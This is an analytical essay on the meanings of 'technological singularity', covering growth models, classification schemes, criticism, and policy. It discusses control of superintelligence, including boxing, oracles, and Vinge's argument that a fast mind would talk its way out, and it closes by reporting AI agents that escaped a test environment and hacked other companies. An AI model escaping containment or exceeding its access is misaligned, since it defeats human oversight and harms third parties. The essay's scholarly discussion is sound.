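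In Kendiukhov's model, human engineers improve AI exponentially until it equals them, and then AI does the engineering and growth becomes hyperbolic. He supposes that people start a hundred times ahead of AI and that computers double in performance every eighteen months. AI then catches up in ten years, and its intelligence reaches infinity about two years later, around 2030. He calls this date an illustration and says it is probably too early. The infinity depends on the assumption that an engineer who is twice as intelligent improves AI at twice the percentage rate. If the rate rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, AI's intelligence keeps growing but never reaches infinity.

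Recent models use estimates of how research responds to effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop in which better AI adds to the research workforce and that workforce builds better AI, and warns that shortages of computing power or data could slow it. Li and colleagues write this kind of loop as:

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the quality of the software, c is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A reaches infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β. Li and colleagues take values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from earlier work. If progress starts at a pace equivalent to doubling every four and a half months, A reaches infinity in less than seventeen months, with each doubling taking about 24% less time than the last. Li and colleagues say these numbers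 are illustrations, not forecasts.

The result is very sensitive to λ. Ord says λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, the exponent falls just below 1 and the singularity disappears. Lowering λ would probably mean estimating β again too, but a conclusion that can change this easily is not much of a guide to the date.

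Randomness makes the date even less certain. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random, which replaces the single date with a range. Even if an observer knew all the parameters, the uncertainty would shrink only in proportion to the time left, so as a percentage of that time it would be as large a month before the explosion as a year before. An explosion is still certain in their model if λ is greater than β, because every random step is an improvement. In Kendiukhov's simulations, which allow setbacks, a process that would explode after 25 steps without randomness took anywhere from about 25 to 200 steps, and sometimes did not explode.

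There is also some doubt about what goes to infinity. Ord points out that in many recent models A measures efficiency, the amount of work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. An infinite A would then mean unlimited labour from workers who are no more intelligent than before. He calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower limit on what might happen, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

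### Is the word only a metaphor?

Walsh points out that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, since many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. He calls this a quibble, and his own definition requires only exponential growth.

Few people would defend the literal reading. Ord writes that he is not sure anyone in the field believes that a real quantity will become infinite. They expect the formula to fail before the date when it would reach infinity, perhaps because ability approaches some upper limit, though it might describe a very large rise before then. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who call singularities "mathematical idealizations" that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Nordhaus compares the singularity to an event horizon, which involves no infinity. Read this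 way, the word is a metaphor for a break, as it was for Ulam and Vinge, and Walsh's point is correct but doesn't undermine this use of the word.

Walsh's second quibble, that the shape of a curve depends on the scale, is a stronger objection to the exponential version, which becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A hyperbola still goes to infinity on that scale, and at the same date. But some other scales have an upper limit. The percentage of people a machine can outperform, for example, can never exceed 100.

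If "singularity" is only a metaphor, the growth curve also no longer determines a date. An exponential curve has no special point, so a forecaster who expects exponential growth has to choose a level, such as human intelligence, and estimate when the curve will reach it. Kendiukhov notes that machines could even reach his weak singularity by linear growth, improving by the same amount every year. The shape of the curve then mainly affects how far off the predicted date might be. If computers double in performance every eighteen months and the forecaster underestimates the human lead tenfold, the crossing comes about five years late. With linear growth, the same mistake would make the wait roughly ten times as long.

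## What have scholars done about the word's many meanings?

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, complained that people were mashing different ideas into "Singularity paste". His post appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), then called the Singularity Institute, so he was an insider. The word still had many meanings five years later, when Danaylov (2012) published the list *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*.

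Some scholars have sorted the word's meanings, and some have looked for what the meanings share. Others have rejected the idea as a religious belief, and still others have kept part of it but used a different word.

### Three schools

Yudkowsky described three schools of thought, each with a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology helps to produce more technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive |
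| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything after that point |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can use their intelligence to become more intelligent still | The process runs away and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits |

He names Kurzweil as an advocate of accelerating change, Vinge of the event horizon, and Good and himself of the intelligence explosion.

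According to Yudkowsky, the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to surpass people by 2050, and also extends today's growth in computing power to predict the computers of 2099. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, she can't make that prediction, because she can't outguess minds more intelligent than her own. If the strong explosion claim is true, her forecast is much too low, because those minds will have been doing the research at the speed of transistors. These two strong claims also conflict with each other, because if nothing about a superhuman mind is predictable, nobody can predict that it will go on improving itself.

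The strong event-horizon claim is the hardest to defend. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play as well as it did. But even someone who barely knew the rules could have predicted losing to it.

He compares the strong explosion claim to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement in intelligence has to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 1.1, a single improvement leads to about 117 in the fiftieth round. If it is 0.9, the first improvement leads to only nine more in total, and the process dies out.

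Yudkowsky's schools don't separate machines from enhanced humans. People with brain implants could start an intelligence explosion by designing better implants, just as a program could by rewriting itself. His third school therefore covers the AI-based singularity and part of the post-human one.

He sorts ideas by their arguments, and he thinks a school needs premises and a conclusion as well as a definition. He therefore leaves out an older definition of the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down, because nothing interesting seems to follow from it. The general sense has a similar problem, because defining the singularity as an irreversible change in human life gives no reason to expect one. Kurzweil has to argue for that separately, with his law of accelerating returns.

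### Nine meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, made a longer list of nine meanings from the literature.

| Meaning | What happens | Needs superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | No |
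| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of new technology | No |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | A superintelligence appears, by whatever route | Yes |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Not necessarily |
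| F. Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organization | Not necessarily |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger benefits but less stability, until there is a crisis | No |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | No |
| I. Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast at a definite date | No |

Only two of Sandberg's nine meanings clearly require a superintelligence, though he doesn't say which do. Proving that superintelligence is impossible would refute those two, but not most of the others.

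A phase transition could resemble the change from single cells to many-celled organisms. Some writers expect humanity to become part of a larger organism in the same way. For the complexity disaster, Sandberg describes a model in which large cities produce more per person than small ones, so they grow faster and faster until they run short of resources. An invention can postpone the collapse, but the city is then larger and growing faster, so it needs the next invention sooner. Eventually it would need inventions faster than anyone could supply them.

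The accelerating-change and inflexion-point definitions are almost opposites, because the first puts the singularity where progress gets faster and faster and the second puts it where progress begins to slow. Sandberg reports a study of the history of physics whose S-curve has its midpoint in 1925, so by the inflexion-point definition physics has already had its singularity.

Sandberg thinks most of the meanings belong to three main groups, which are nearly the same as Yudkowsky's schools. He adds that a singularity may be global or local (confined to one machine or small group), and may happen on any of four timescales, from that of computers to that of history. Nine meanings, two scopes and four timescales give 72 combinations, though not all make sense.

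His list is better for classifying ideas than writers, because a single work can fit several of the meanings. He finds several in Vinge's 1993 essay and puts Hanson's history of growth under A, F and H. Sandberg (2011) kept all nine meanings when he restated the list in *Models of a Singularity*.

### A common core

Eden and colleagues looked for what all accounts of the singularity share, and found acceleration and discontinuity. In their overview chapter, acceleration is a rate of growth "in some quantity", such as computing power per dollar or economic output. A discontinuity is a turning point in human history, which may take a few hours or many years. They treat having both as necessary and sufficient for something to count as an account of a singularity.

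They offered this as a test for manuscripts. An editor can use it to judge whether an essay is about a singularity, but not to determine whether one has happened.

Eden (2016) adds superintelligence as a third condition in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers. He explains that the earlier chapter left it out because it seemed implied. But that chapter praises the Tofflers for observing both acceleration and discontinuity in *Future Shock*, a book about the move to a knowledge-based economy. That move didn't require anyone to be more intelligent than people already were, so the Tofflers' account meets the first two conditions but not the third.

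The table applies both tests to four writers.

| | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence | 2012 test | 2016 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Yes, in computing | Yes, if a catastrophe counts | Present but not essential | Passes | Fails, if it must be essential |
| The Tofflers | Yes, in output and much else | Yes | No | Pass | Fail |
| Kurzweil | Yes | Yes, in human life | Yes | Passes | Passes |
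| Chaisson | Yes, in energy use | Yes, but one of many | Doubtful | Passes | Doubtful |

Joy meets the 2012 test because he expects computers to improve enormously and thinks the result could end human history. His essay discusses machines that outdo people at everything, but his case for relinquishment doesn't depend on them, because it also covers plagues and gray goo. It doesn't depend on acceleration either, though acceleration helps explain why he thought the danger was close.

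The Tofflers reported that the output of rich countries was doubling every fifteen years and that the doubling time was shrinking. They also thought the new economy divided history in two. Their account easily meets both of the 2012 conditions and fails the 2016 test only because it doesn't include superintelligence.

Kurzweil passes both tests, but the discontinuity he describes is in human life. He calls the singularity a "rupture in the fabric of human history", although his exponential curves have no break in them.

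The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson is the hardest of the four to classify. In his chapter for the collection by Eden and colleagues, he measures how much energy flows through each kilogram of a system every second. The figure is about 0.0002 watts for the Sun, 2 for a human body, 15 for a human brain and 3,000 for a jet aircraft. When he plots such systems by the date they first appeared, the figure rises faster and faster over fourteen billion years. He treats the figure as a measure of complexity, and concludes that machines may well overtake people, as living things overtook stars. But he sees no reason to think this step will matter more than the earlier ones.

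Eden says that Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson's chapter doesn't quite fit this description, because he uses "singularity" for any major milestone in evolution and says there have been many. He therefore accepts discontinuities and denies only that the next one is special.

It's less clear that he accepts superintelligence. He expects something more complex than humanity, but by his measure a jet aircraft is already about 200 times as complex as a human brain without being more intelligent. He also distrusts forecasts and acknowledges that people may simply learn to live alongside their machines.

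Acceleration may not be necessary. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. If nearly all people score between 95 and 105 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain a point a year, then machines do worse than almost everyone for 95 years and better than almost everyone ten years later. Many people would be astonished, even though progress never sped up. A linear takeover could in time produce the superhuman minds that Vinge predicted, but it would fail both of Eden's tests.

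The condition is also very easy to meet if acceleration in any quantity counts, because in most periods a writer could find something that was growing faster than before.

Eden also proposes asking whether a writer means a singularity of artificial intelligence or one of intelligence amplification. This is a useful question, and the media often confuse the two. But he also describes the AI version as one of the greatest threats to humanity and the amplification version as its "most magnificent transcendence". That mixes up what causes a singularity with whether it is beneficial. Good hoped for a docile machine that would help people, and Roden worries that posthumans might abandon human morality. The division also separates the rise of AI from people's merger with it, which Kurzweil treats together.

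### Is it a religious belief?

Yudkowsky mockingly listed a fourth meaning of the singularity, held by people who have only read about it second-hand. To them, it is a "geek religion" in which some crazy nerds expect something huge to happen. Journalists often make this comparison to religion. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* cites Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines and a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead as examples of smart people believing preposterous things. Two chapters in the collection by Eden and colleagues turn the comparison into an argument, and the editors printed replies to both.

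In *Software Immortals*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot calls the hope that people will live on as computer programs "techno-supernaturalism". Many older religions hold that a soul survives the body and that God raises the dead. Techno-supernaturalism replaces the soul with a program and God with superintelligent machines, which bring back the dead as simulations. Both promise a happiness that nobody can yet understand. The twelfth-century rabbi Maimonides wrote that no one on earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come, and Bostrom, in an imaginary letter from the future, describes a posthuman joy that people "cannot fathom".

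The likeness doesn't show that the hope is false, so Proudfoot also gives an argument about personal identity. Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern of information, which could survive in a computer after the brain has died. Suppose engineers copy Anna's pattern and, after her death, start two copies, one on the internet and one in a robot near a distant star. If both copies are Anna, they are the same person, even though they lead separate lives. A rule against starting more than one copy wouldn't solve the problem, because if the robot isn't Anna when there is a second copy, it's hard to see how the absence of that copy could make it Anna.

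Upgrades are also a problem for the view that Anna is a pattern, because changing the pattern seems to replace her with someone else. A defender could say that she survives as long as the change is small, but many small changes can add up to a completely different pattern.

Proudfoot concludes that the belief depends on faith. Kurzweil admits that a copy made while he was alive would not be him, but still believes that a person is a pattern. Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what seems to our understanding to be false. That's a little harsh, because people often keep a theory while they look for an answer to a serious objection. She makes a stronger point when she asks why superintelligent machines would bring back the dead, since the writers she criticizes answer mainly by assuming that the machines will be grateful or curious.

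Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, agreed in his reply that the parallels with religion are close. But he called the argument about copies "analytic nitpicking", because he considers personal identity too vague for strict logic. He says he has changed almost completely since childhood and is the same person only because the changes were continuous. A simulation made decades after someone's death would lack that continuity, as well as the person's body and surroundings. But he thinks a person might survive if engineers replaced parts of the body gradually.

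Heylighen's alternative resembles Kurzweil's merger with implants. Proudfoot's argument about copies is therefore much stronger against uploading than against the merger, and it doesn't apply to Good's intelligence explosion, which doesn't require any human to survive as software. She acknowledges that explaining the belief as a way to cope with the fear of death doesn't make the singularity hypothesis false.

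Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello aim at the AI-based singularity instead. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, they compare it with the miracles of Christianity, because both are momentous, unseen and far away in time. They say there are three possible bases for believing in such an event:

- A rationalist has a valid argument whose premises are all at least probable.
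- An empiricist relies on direct perception, perhaps with some reasoning added.
- A fideist believes with little or no evidence.

They then examine Chalmers's argument, which they think is valid. Its first premise, that people will create human-level AI, isn't certain, because human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. It isn't evident to the senses either, because in 2012 a toddler used language far better than any machine, and no machine could write simple programs as well as a mediocre beginner. They don't find the premises probable, partly because nobody had explained what a superhuman mind would have that a human mind lacks. They conclude by elimination that believers in the singularity are fideists, but add that the belief could still turn out to be true.

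Vinge replied that strict rationalism is little use outside mathematics, and that people who plan for the future consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He also used his idea of a "weakly superhuman" mind to answer the demand for a difference between human and superhuman minds. A machine that passes the Turing test and then runs much faster would have such a mind, and building one is as specific a goal as passing the test.

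In a separate reply, Michael Anissimov wrote that the authors had no good reason to think that human brains can do more than a computer. He compared the idea to earlier beliefs that people are separate from the animal kingdom. His reply bears on whether the first premise is probable, but it doesn't show that the premise is certain. To deny certainty, the authors needed only the possibility that brains can do more.

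The scheme of three bases is the weakest part of the case. It would class most people who hold a view about the next hundred years as fideists, since forecasts usually rest on trends and comparisons rather than direct perception or valid deduction. It's also too generous in another respect. If each of Chalmers's three premises had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be only a 34% chance that all three were true, yet the scheme would still count a believer as a rationalist.

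The examples from 2012 are also out of date, because AI systems now hold conversations and write programs. This progress makes Chalmers's first premise more probable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will go on to create superintelligence.

### Changing the word

Bostrom gave up the word in *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people had used it confusedly in many senses, and that it had acquired connotations of technological utopia and the end of the world. Most of these senses and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred more precise terms.

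The Singularity Institute had dropped the word a year earlier. It sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University in late 2012 and agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two organizations, becoming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. The institute had used the word fairly strictly, for the creation of "smarter-than-human intelligence". Singularity University kept its name and came to apply the word to almost any disruptive technology.

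Writers on AI now often use one of three other terms.

| Term | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | The feedback loop in which intelligence produces more intelligence | The claim that the future is unknowable |
| Transformative AI | A very large effect on human life | Superintelligence, self-improvement and any particular speed |
| Takeoff | The speed of the change | Any claim about whether the result is good or can be understood |

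The term "intelligence explosion" is closest in meaning to the AI-based singularity. In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky used it when asking how much more intelligence a mind gains by investing its intelligence in improving itself.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is close to the general sense of "singularity", except that the cause has to be AI. He uses the two revolutions, which are awkward cases for the general sense, to show how large a change he means.

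"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how this would happen in 2008. Both expected very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky thought a single project might suddenly pull ahead of everyone else, while Hanson thought the growth would spread through the economy.

The term "takeoff" is also ambiguous. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts for decades or centuries. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called it slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would almost meet Nordhaus's definition of an economic singularity. Christiano also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely, so the two terms are compatible.

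None of the three terms is a good replacement for "post-human singularity". People who enhanced their own minds could cause an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky's example of brain implants shows, but most recent work that uses the term "intelligence explosion" is about AI.

In 2025, Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* subdivided the term "intelligence explosion" as well, according to what AI must improve to keep progress accelerating. In a software explosion, better software is enough. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip technology, and a full-stack explosion needs improvements in chip production too. The types differ in speed, because training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. Thorstad's objection that factories take time to build is much stronger against a full-stack explosion than against a software explosion, which can run on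 existing chips.

Researchers still use the older word, "singularity", sometimes with a narrower meaning. Li and colleagues put it in the title of a 2026 paper because their equations reach infinity at a definite time. Ord's paper from the same year has "intelligence explosions" in its title. Company executives also used "singularity" in 2025 and 2026, usually much more loosely.

AI companies' safety policies tend to name testable abilities. In 2025 Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lists "AI self-improvement" among the risks it tracks. A model would reach the highest level if it could do AI research better than human scientists, or if it made a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace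 for several months.

OpenAI describes this level as recursive self-improvement and equates it with fully automated AI research. But even fully automated research could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

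## How does the choice of definition change what is being argued?

In the summary by Eden and colleagues, forecasters expect a singularity because of "accelerating progress" in AI, robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. An argument from acceleration has four steps:

1. Technology has progressed faster and faster.
2. It will probably keep speeding up for some decades.
3. If it does, there will be a singularity.
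4. So there will probably be a singularity.

The first two steps are the same under every definition, but the third is a different claim under each. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann describes the singularity as exponential growth taken to its logical conclusion. He lists things believers expect, including superintelligent organisms, robots in the bloodstream, and uploaded minds in a virtual paradise. These are separate inventions, and a curve of overall progress can't show which will arrive or in what order.

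### The shared premises

The first step has reasonable support over the long run. Roots of Progress' *The Flywheel* describes total economic output as accelerating gradually throughout human history and even before it. Output per person rose very slowly for long periods because the population grew about as fast as the economy. So a writer who measures total output will find acceleration much earlier than one who measures output per person.

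ITIF, an American think tank on technology policy, objected in 2019 that people have long believed the pace of change became unprecedented in their own time. After seeing a huge electric dynamo in Paris in 1900, Henry Adams wrote of having his "historical neck broken". This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of acceleration, but it doesn't show that the feeling is wrong. If progress had been speeding up all along, every generation would have been right to think its own era the fastest yet.

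The second step is weaker because world output has fallen behind its accelerating trend since about 1970, and computing has become cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Some fields may still speed up while others slow down, so it matters which fields the third step depends on.

### One argument, three conclusions

For a singularity in the general sense, the third step needs two extra premises: faster progress has to change how people live, and the change has to be irreversible. Both are plausible, though faster progress doesn't automatically change how people live. According to Roots of Progress, early growth in knowledge and wealth mostly supported a larger and more powerful society and transformed the lives of a small elite. Technology advanced for centuries while most people went on working the land.

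The AI-based version needs more:

- AI is one of the fields that keep advancing, and it advances far enough to match human researchers.
- Machines at that level can do the research that improves AI.
- Their gains don't shrink so fast that the process stalls.
- Nothing else stops it, such as a war or a ban.

Anyone who accepts these premises hardly needs the first two steps of the original argument. Good's intelligence explosion could follow a century of slow, steady progress, as long as that progress eventually produced a machine that could design a better one. Past acceleration is then mainly useful for estimating when the explosion would happen.

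Arguing that the result would be dangerous takes further premises. John Danaher, who writes on the philosophy of technology, sets them out in *The Singularity - Overview and Framework* (2012). His "explosion thesis" is Good's claim that each AI will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit. The "unfriendliness thesis" is that an AI more intelligent than people would very probably have goals opposed to theirs, or act against their goals. The "inevitability thesis" is that people cannot avoid creating such an AI. Only someone who accepts all three, and also thinks the AI would have the power to act on its goals, has to expect a catastrophe.

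People who accept the intelligence explosion can still disagree about how soon to build superintelligence. If greater intelligence makes a mind more moral, they should build it as soon as possible. If it doesn't, they should first find out how to give a machine good goals. Danaher also rejects a popular argument for the unfriendliness thesis, that most possible minds would have goals opposed to ours. This argument works only if engineers are equally likely to build any possible mind.

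In 2012 Danaher put the chance that people will create an AI more intelligent than themselves at about 75%, and thought it more likely than not that such an AI would have goals opposed to ours. If "more likely than not" means 60%, and there is also a 60% chance that nobody prevents or contains the unfriendly AI, the chance of the whole sequence is 27%. Someone could therefore find every step probable and still think the catastrophe improbable, though a 27% chance would still be alarming.

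The post-human version needs different premises. Methods of enhancing people have to keep improving, and a brain has to be able to use what engineers add to it, unless people become software instead. Enough people have to want these changes. Enhancement also has to keep up with AI, or machines will overtake people before people can change themselves. Eden calls this a race between artificial and posthuman superintelligence, and quotes Pearce's question, "Will our successors be our descendants?"

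The argument from acceleration helps least here. Its best evidence is about computers, which engineers can redesign and test without risking anyone's health. Brain surgery has no comparable record of doubling. Transpolitica points out that Kurzweil clarifies his broad definition of the Singularity in his book's subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*. A reader persuaded by his growth curves may accept the definition, but would need the extra premises about brains to accept the subtitle's claim.

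| | AI-based | Post-human | General sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Machines become more intelligent than people and keep improving | People change themselves until they are no longer human in the present sense | Technology changes human life irreversibly |
| Mechanism | AI systems do the research that produces better AI | Implants, gene editing or brain emulation | Any technology |
| Support | AI makes research progress without human help, and each doubling in ability takes less time | Healthy people think far better with an implant, or a copied brain works | A change in how people live that they could not undo |
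| Refutation | Machines do all the research and still stall near the human level | Brains cannot use artificial parts, and editing and emulation fail too | Daily life stays much the same, but only if the claim includes a date |
| Who comes after | Machines, perhaps with people | Enhanced people or copies of them | People who live differently, or nobody |
| Policy | Align, oversee and perhaps slow down AI | Test enhancements and decide who gets them | Judge each technology, and give up the worst |

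### Objections that miss

If ideas for improving AI get harder to find quickly enough, as Thorstad expects, there will be no intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's merger would also become less likely, because he relies on machines that improve their own designs. But a singularity in the general sense could still happen. Even if AI never got beyond the level of a competent office worker, companies could run millions of copies, and that alone might change working life permanently. Danaher similarly thinks that if machines surpassed people without setting off an intelligence explosion, many of the good and bad consequences would still follow, though perhaps less severely.

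Of the entries in the table, slow progress in brain interfaces counts against only the merger. Gene editing and brain emulation have their own difficulties, and the AI-based singularity doesn't depend on brain interfaces. Slow progress may even make the AI-based singularity more worrying, because if Eden is right about the race, every year of delay for implants makes machines more likely to win.

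Modis's claim that growth curves level off counts against step 2, so it weakens every version that relies on acceleration. How much it weakens them depends on where the curve flattens. The AI-based singularity fails only if progress stops before machines can improve themselves, or too soon afterwards. The general sense doesn't require growth to continue. Literacy, for example, has to stop growing at 100%, but a country where everyone can read is permanently different from one where nobody can.

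The objection that the singularity claim is too vague to be false is most serious for the general sense. Eden and colleagues' summary gives a deadline, the middle of this century, but no way to tell whether a change to civilization is "radical". By contrast, Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 and Kurzweil's forecast of viable nanobots by the 2020s were specific enough to test, and both were wrong.

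Giving a precise date doesn't make the underlying claim testable. When the date passes, a forecaster can move it and keep the prediction, and Chalmers's qualification "absent defeaters" also lets them blame the failure on some obstacle. They can avoid this by stating in advance what would count against the claim. For the AI-based version, a good candidate is a long period in which AI does nearly all AI research and progress still slows down.

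### Retreating to the weaker claim

Suppose a speaker predicts a superintelligence within ten years, and a critic replies that research gets harder as it goes on. The speaker answers that nobody can deny how much technology has already changed our lives, and later goes back to talking about superintelligence. She has defended a general claim that the critic never disputed, but has not answered the objection to her prediction.

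Published arguments rarely do this so crudely. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, is a milder case. It replies to recent sceptics of the "singularity hypothesis". Thorstad criticizes the hypothesis that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, after which "our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents". In *Rebooting the Singularity*, the hypothesis is that "a period of rapid technological progress" will begin once AI can contribute to AI research.

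The second hypothesis is much easier to satisfy. Technology could advance five times faster than usual for ten years without any machine becoming superintelligent. A good case for such a period would therefore not refute Thorstad, even though both sides use the same name for their subject. The second hypothesis is still narrower than the general sense, because Davidson and his co-author require AI to help improve AI.

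The best defence of people who use the weaker definition is that they state it openly, and that the weaker claim may be the one that matters, because fifty years of progress in ten would be hard for any government to handle. Critics may also be attacking an unnecessarily extreme version. This defence works as long as nobody draws conclusions that need the stronger claim, such as that people will soon be to machines what mice are to us.

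Eden does the opposite, moving from the general claim to the bold one. He writes that von Neumann's notion of a singularity "coincides in time and nature" with Alan Turing's expectation that machines would match average human intelligence. Ulam's sentence mentions neither a date nor machines, so Eden's best defence is that von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, probably had computers in mind.

The 2012 essay collection *The Singularity Hypothesis* has a similar mismatch. Its opening summary defines the singularity broadly, as a radical change to civilization, but the main parts in its contents list are about artificial superintelligence, concerns about it, posthuman superintelligence, and scepticism. No part is about a singularity without superintelligence. The editors defend this by saying they thought superintelligence was implied.

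### Dating the unforeseeable

In 1993 Vinge called the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In the same essay he forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years. It seems odd to predict the timing of an event so precisely while being sure that nobody can know what it will be like.

Vinge has a good answer. He based his date on the progress of computer hardware before the singularity, when the old models still hold, so he could estimate when it would happen without knowing what would come after it.

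That defence doesn't cover everything he wrote. He also expected developments that people had thought a million years away to happen, probably, "in the next century". If the singularity came by 2023, most of that century would come after it. He could fairly say that he was predicting only how much would change, not what the changes would be, but this means that some of the old models still hold, including the one that links greater intelligence to faster invention.

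Kurzweil's forecasts go much further past the Singularity. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* predicted about twenty thousand years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the century's initial rate. If the rate doubles every ten years, as he assumed, about 98% of that progress comes after 2045, his date for the Singularity. His position is consistent because he never claimed that foresight stops there. But anyone who combines his growth curve with Vinge's horizon has to explain how the curve can continue through a point where the old models fail.

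The Philosophers' Magazine article *Will technology help us transcend the human condition?* treats the singularity's outcome as literally unforeseeable. It argues that if the idea is serious, the only certainty is that "we do not have the slightest idea what will happen". People might merge with machines and become immortal, or the machines might take over and people might vanish.

If that were strictly true, no policy would make sense. A government could not prefer safe AI to unsafe AI if it had no idea which would turn out better. Anyone who proposes a remedy has to assume that some choices made beforehand will still affect what happens afterwards.

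### Three kinds of remedy

The remedy for the AI-based singularity is alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people want) together with human oversight. The danger is more that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people than that it would hate them. Eden gives the example of the sea mink, which hunters wiped out for its fur without setting out to exterminate it. A superintelligence might treat people the same way if they were an obstacle or had something it could use.

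Eden reviews three ways to control such a machine. Engineers could build human values into it, but people disagree about morality, and programmers can rarely prove that a complex program does what they intended. They could shut the machine in a sealed environment, but Vinge argued that a much faster mind would free itself by giving helpful advice. Or they could build an "oracle" that only answers yes or no. This looks safer because a single answer conveys little, but an oracle that people consulted about everything would still have great influence.

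None of these methods transfers easily to enhanced people, even though Eden warns that posthumans could be just as indifferent as machines. Building values into a person's brain would be abuse, and keeping people in a sealed environment would be imprisonment. A policy for the post-human singularity needs other tools, such as medical regulation, ordinary law, and rules about who may buy enhancements.

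The philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes enhancement partly because enhanced people would probably not share everyone else's values. Danaher replies that this may not bother us if we are the ones being enhanced, just as adults don't usually regret having lost their childhood values. But access matters, because his reply applies only to people who get the enhancement. If one person in ten can afford it, the other nine have to live with that person's new values and compete with them for work.

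Free access for everyone would reduce this inequality, but it would put more pressure on people who want to refuse. It would not make AI safer unless enhanced people were better at controlling machines. It also would not protect anyone from Joy's engineered plague, since a virus can kill very intelligent people too.

Joy's relinquishment covers the widest range of outcomes. If it worked, giving up whole fields of research could prevent a plague, an AI-based singularity and a merger with machines. But it would also prevent good outcomes, including the one Kurzweil hopes for. Someone who fears only superintelligence has no reason to give up genetics research.

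Eden doubts that a ban would work even for AI alone. Writing in 2016, he expected it to push research underground, to private laboratories and independent programmers whom nobody monitors, while governments and companies broke the rules to gain an advantage. His point about underground research is weaker now for the most capable systems, because training them takes large data centres that are hard to hide, but his point about governments and companies is as strong as ever.

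Eden is more hopeful about a smaller measure. In the 1970s biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms), and at the Asilomar conference they drew up safety guidelines so that the research could continue. Eden says that everyone observed the moratorium. He also says that AI differs in an important way, because the dangers discussed at Asilomar seemed immediate, while human-level AI then seemed at least fifteen years away.

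### "Pacing the Frontier"

By July 2026 some of the danger from AI looked immediate too. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

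Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full letter, along with comments from people who signed it. The letter's 1,224 signatories write that AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They see a real risk that AI's abilities will then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, but because no company or country wants to do so alone, they ask the government to support an international effort to develop ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

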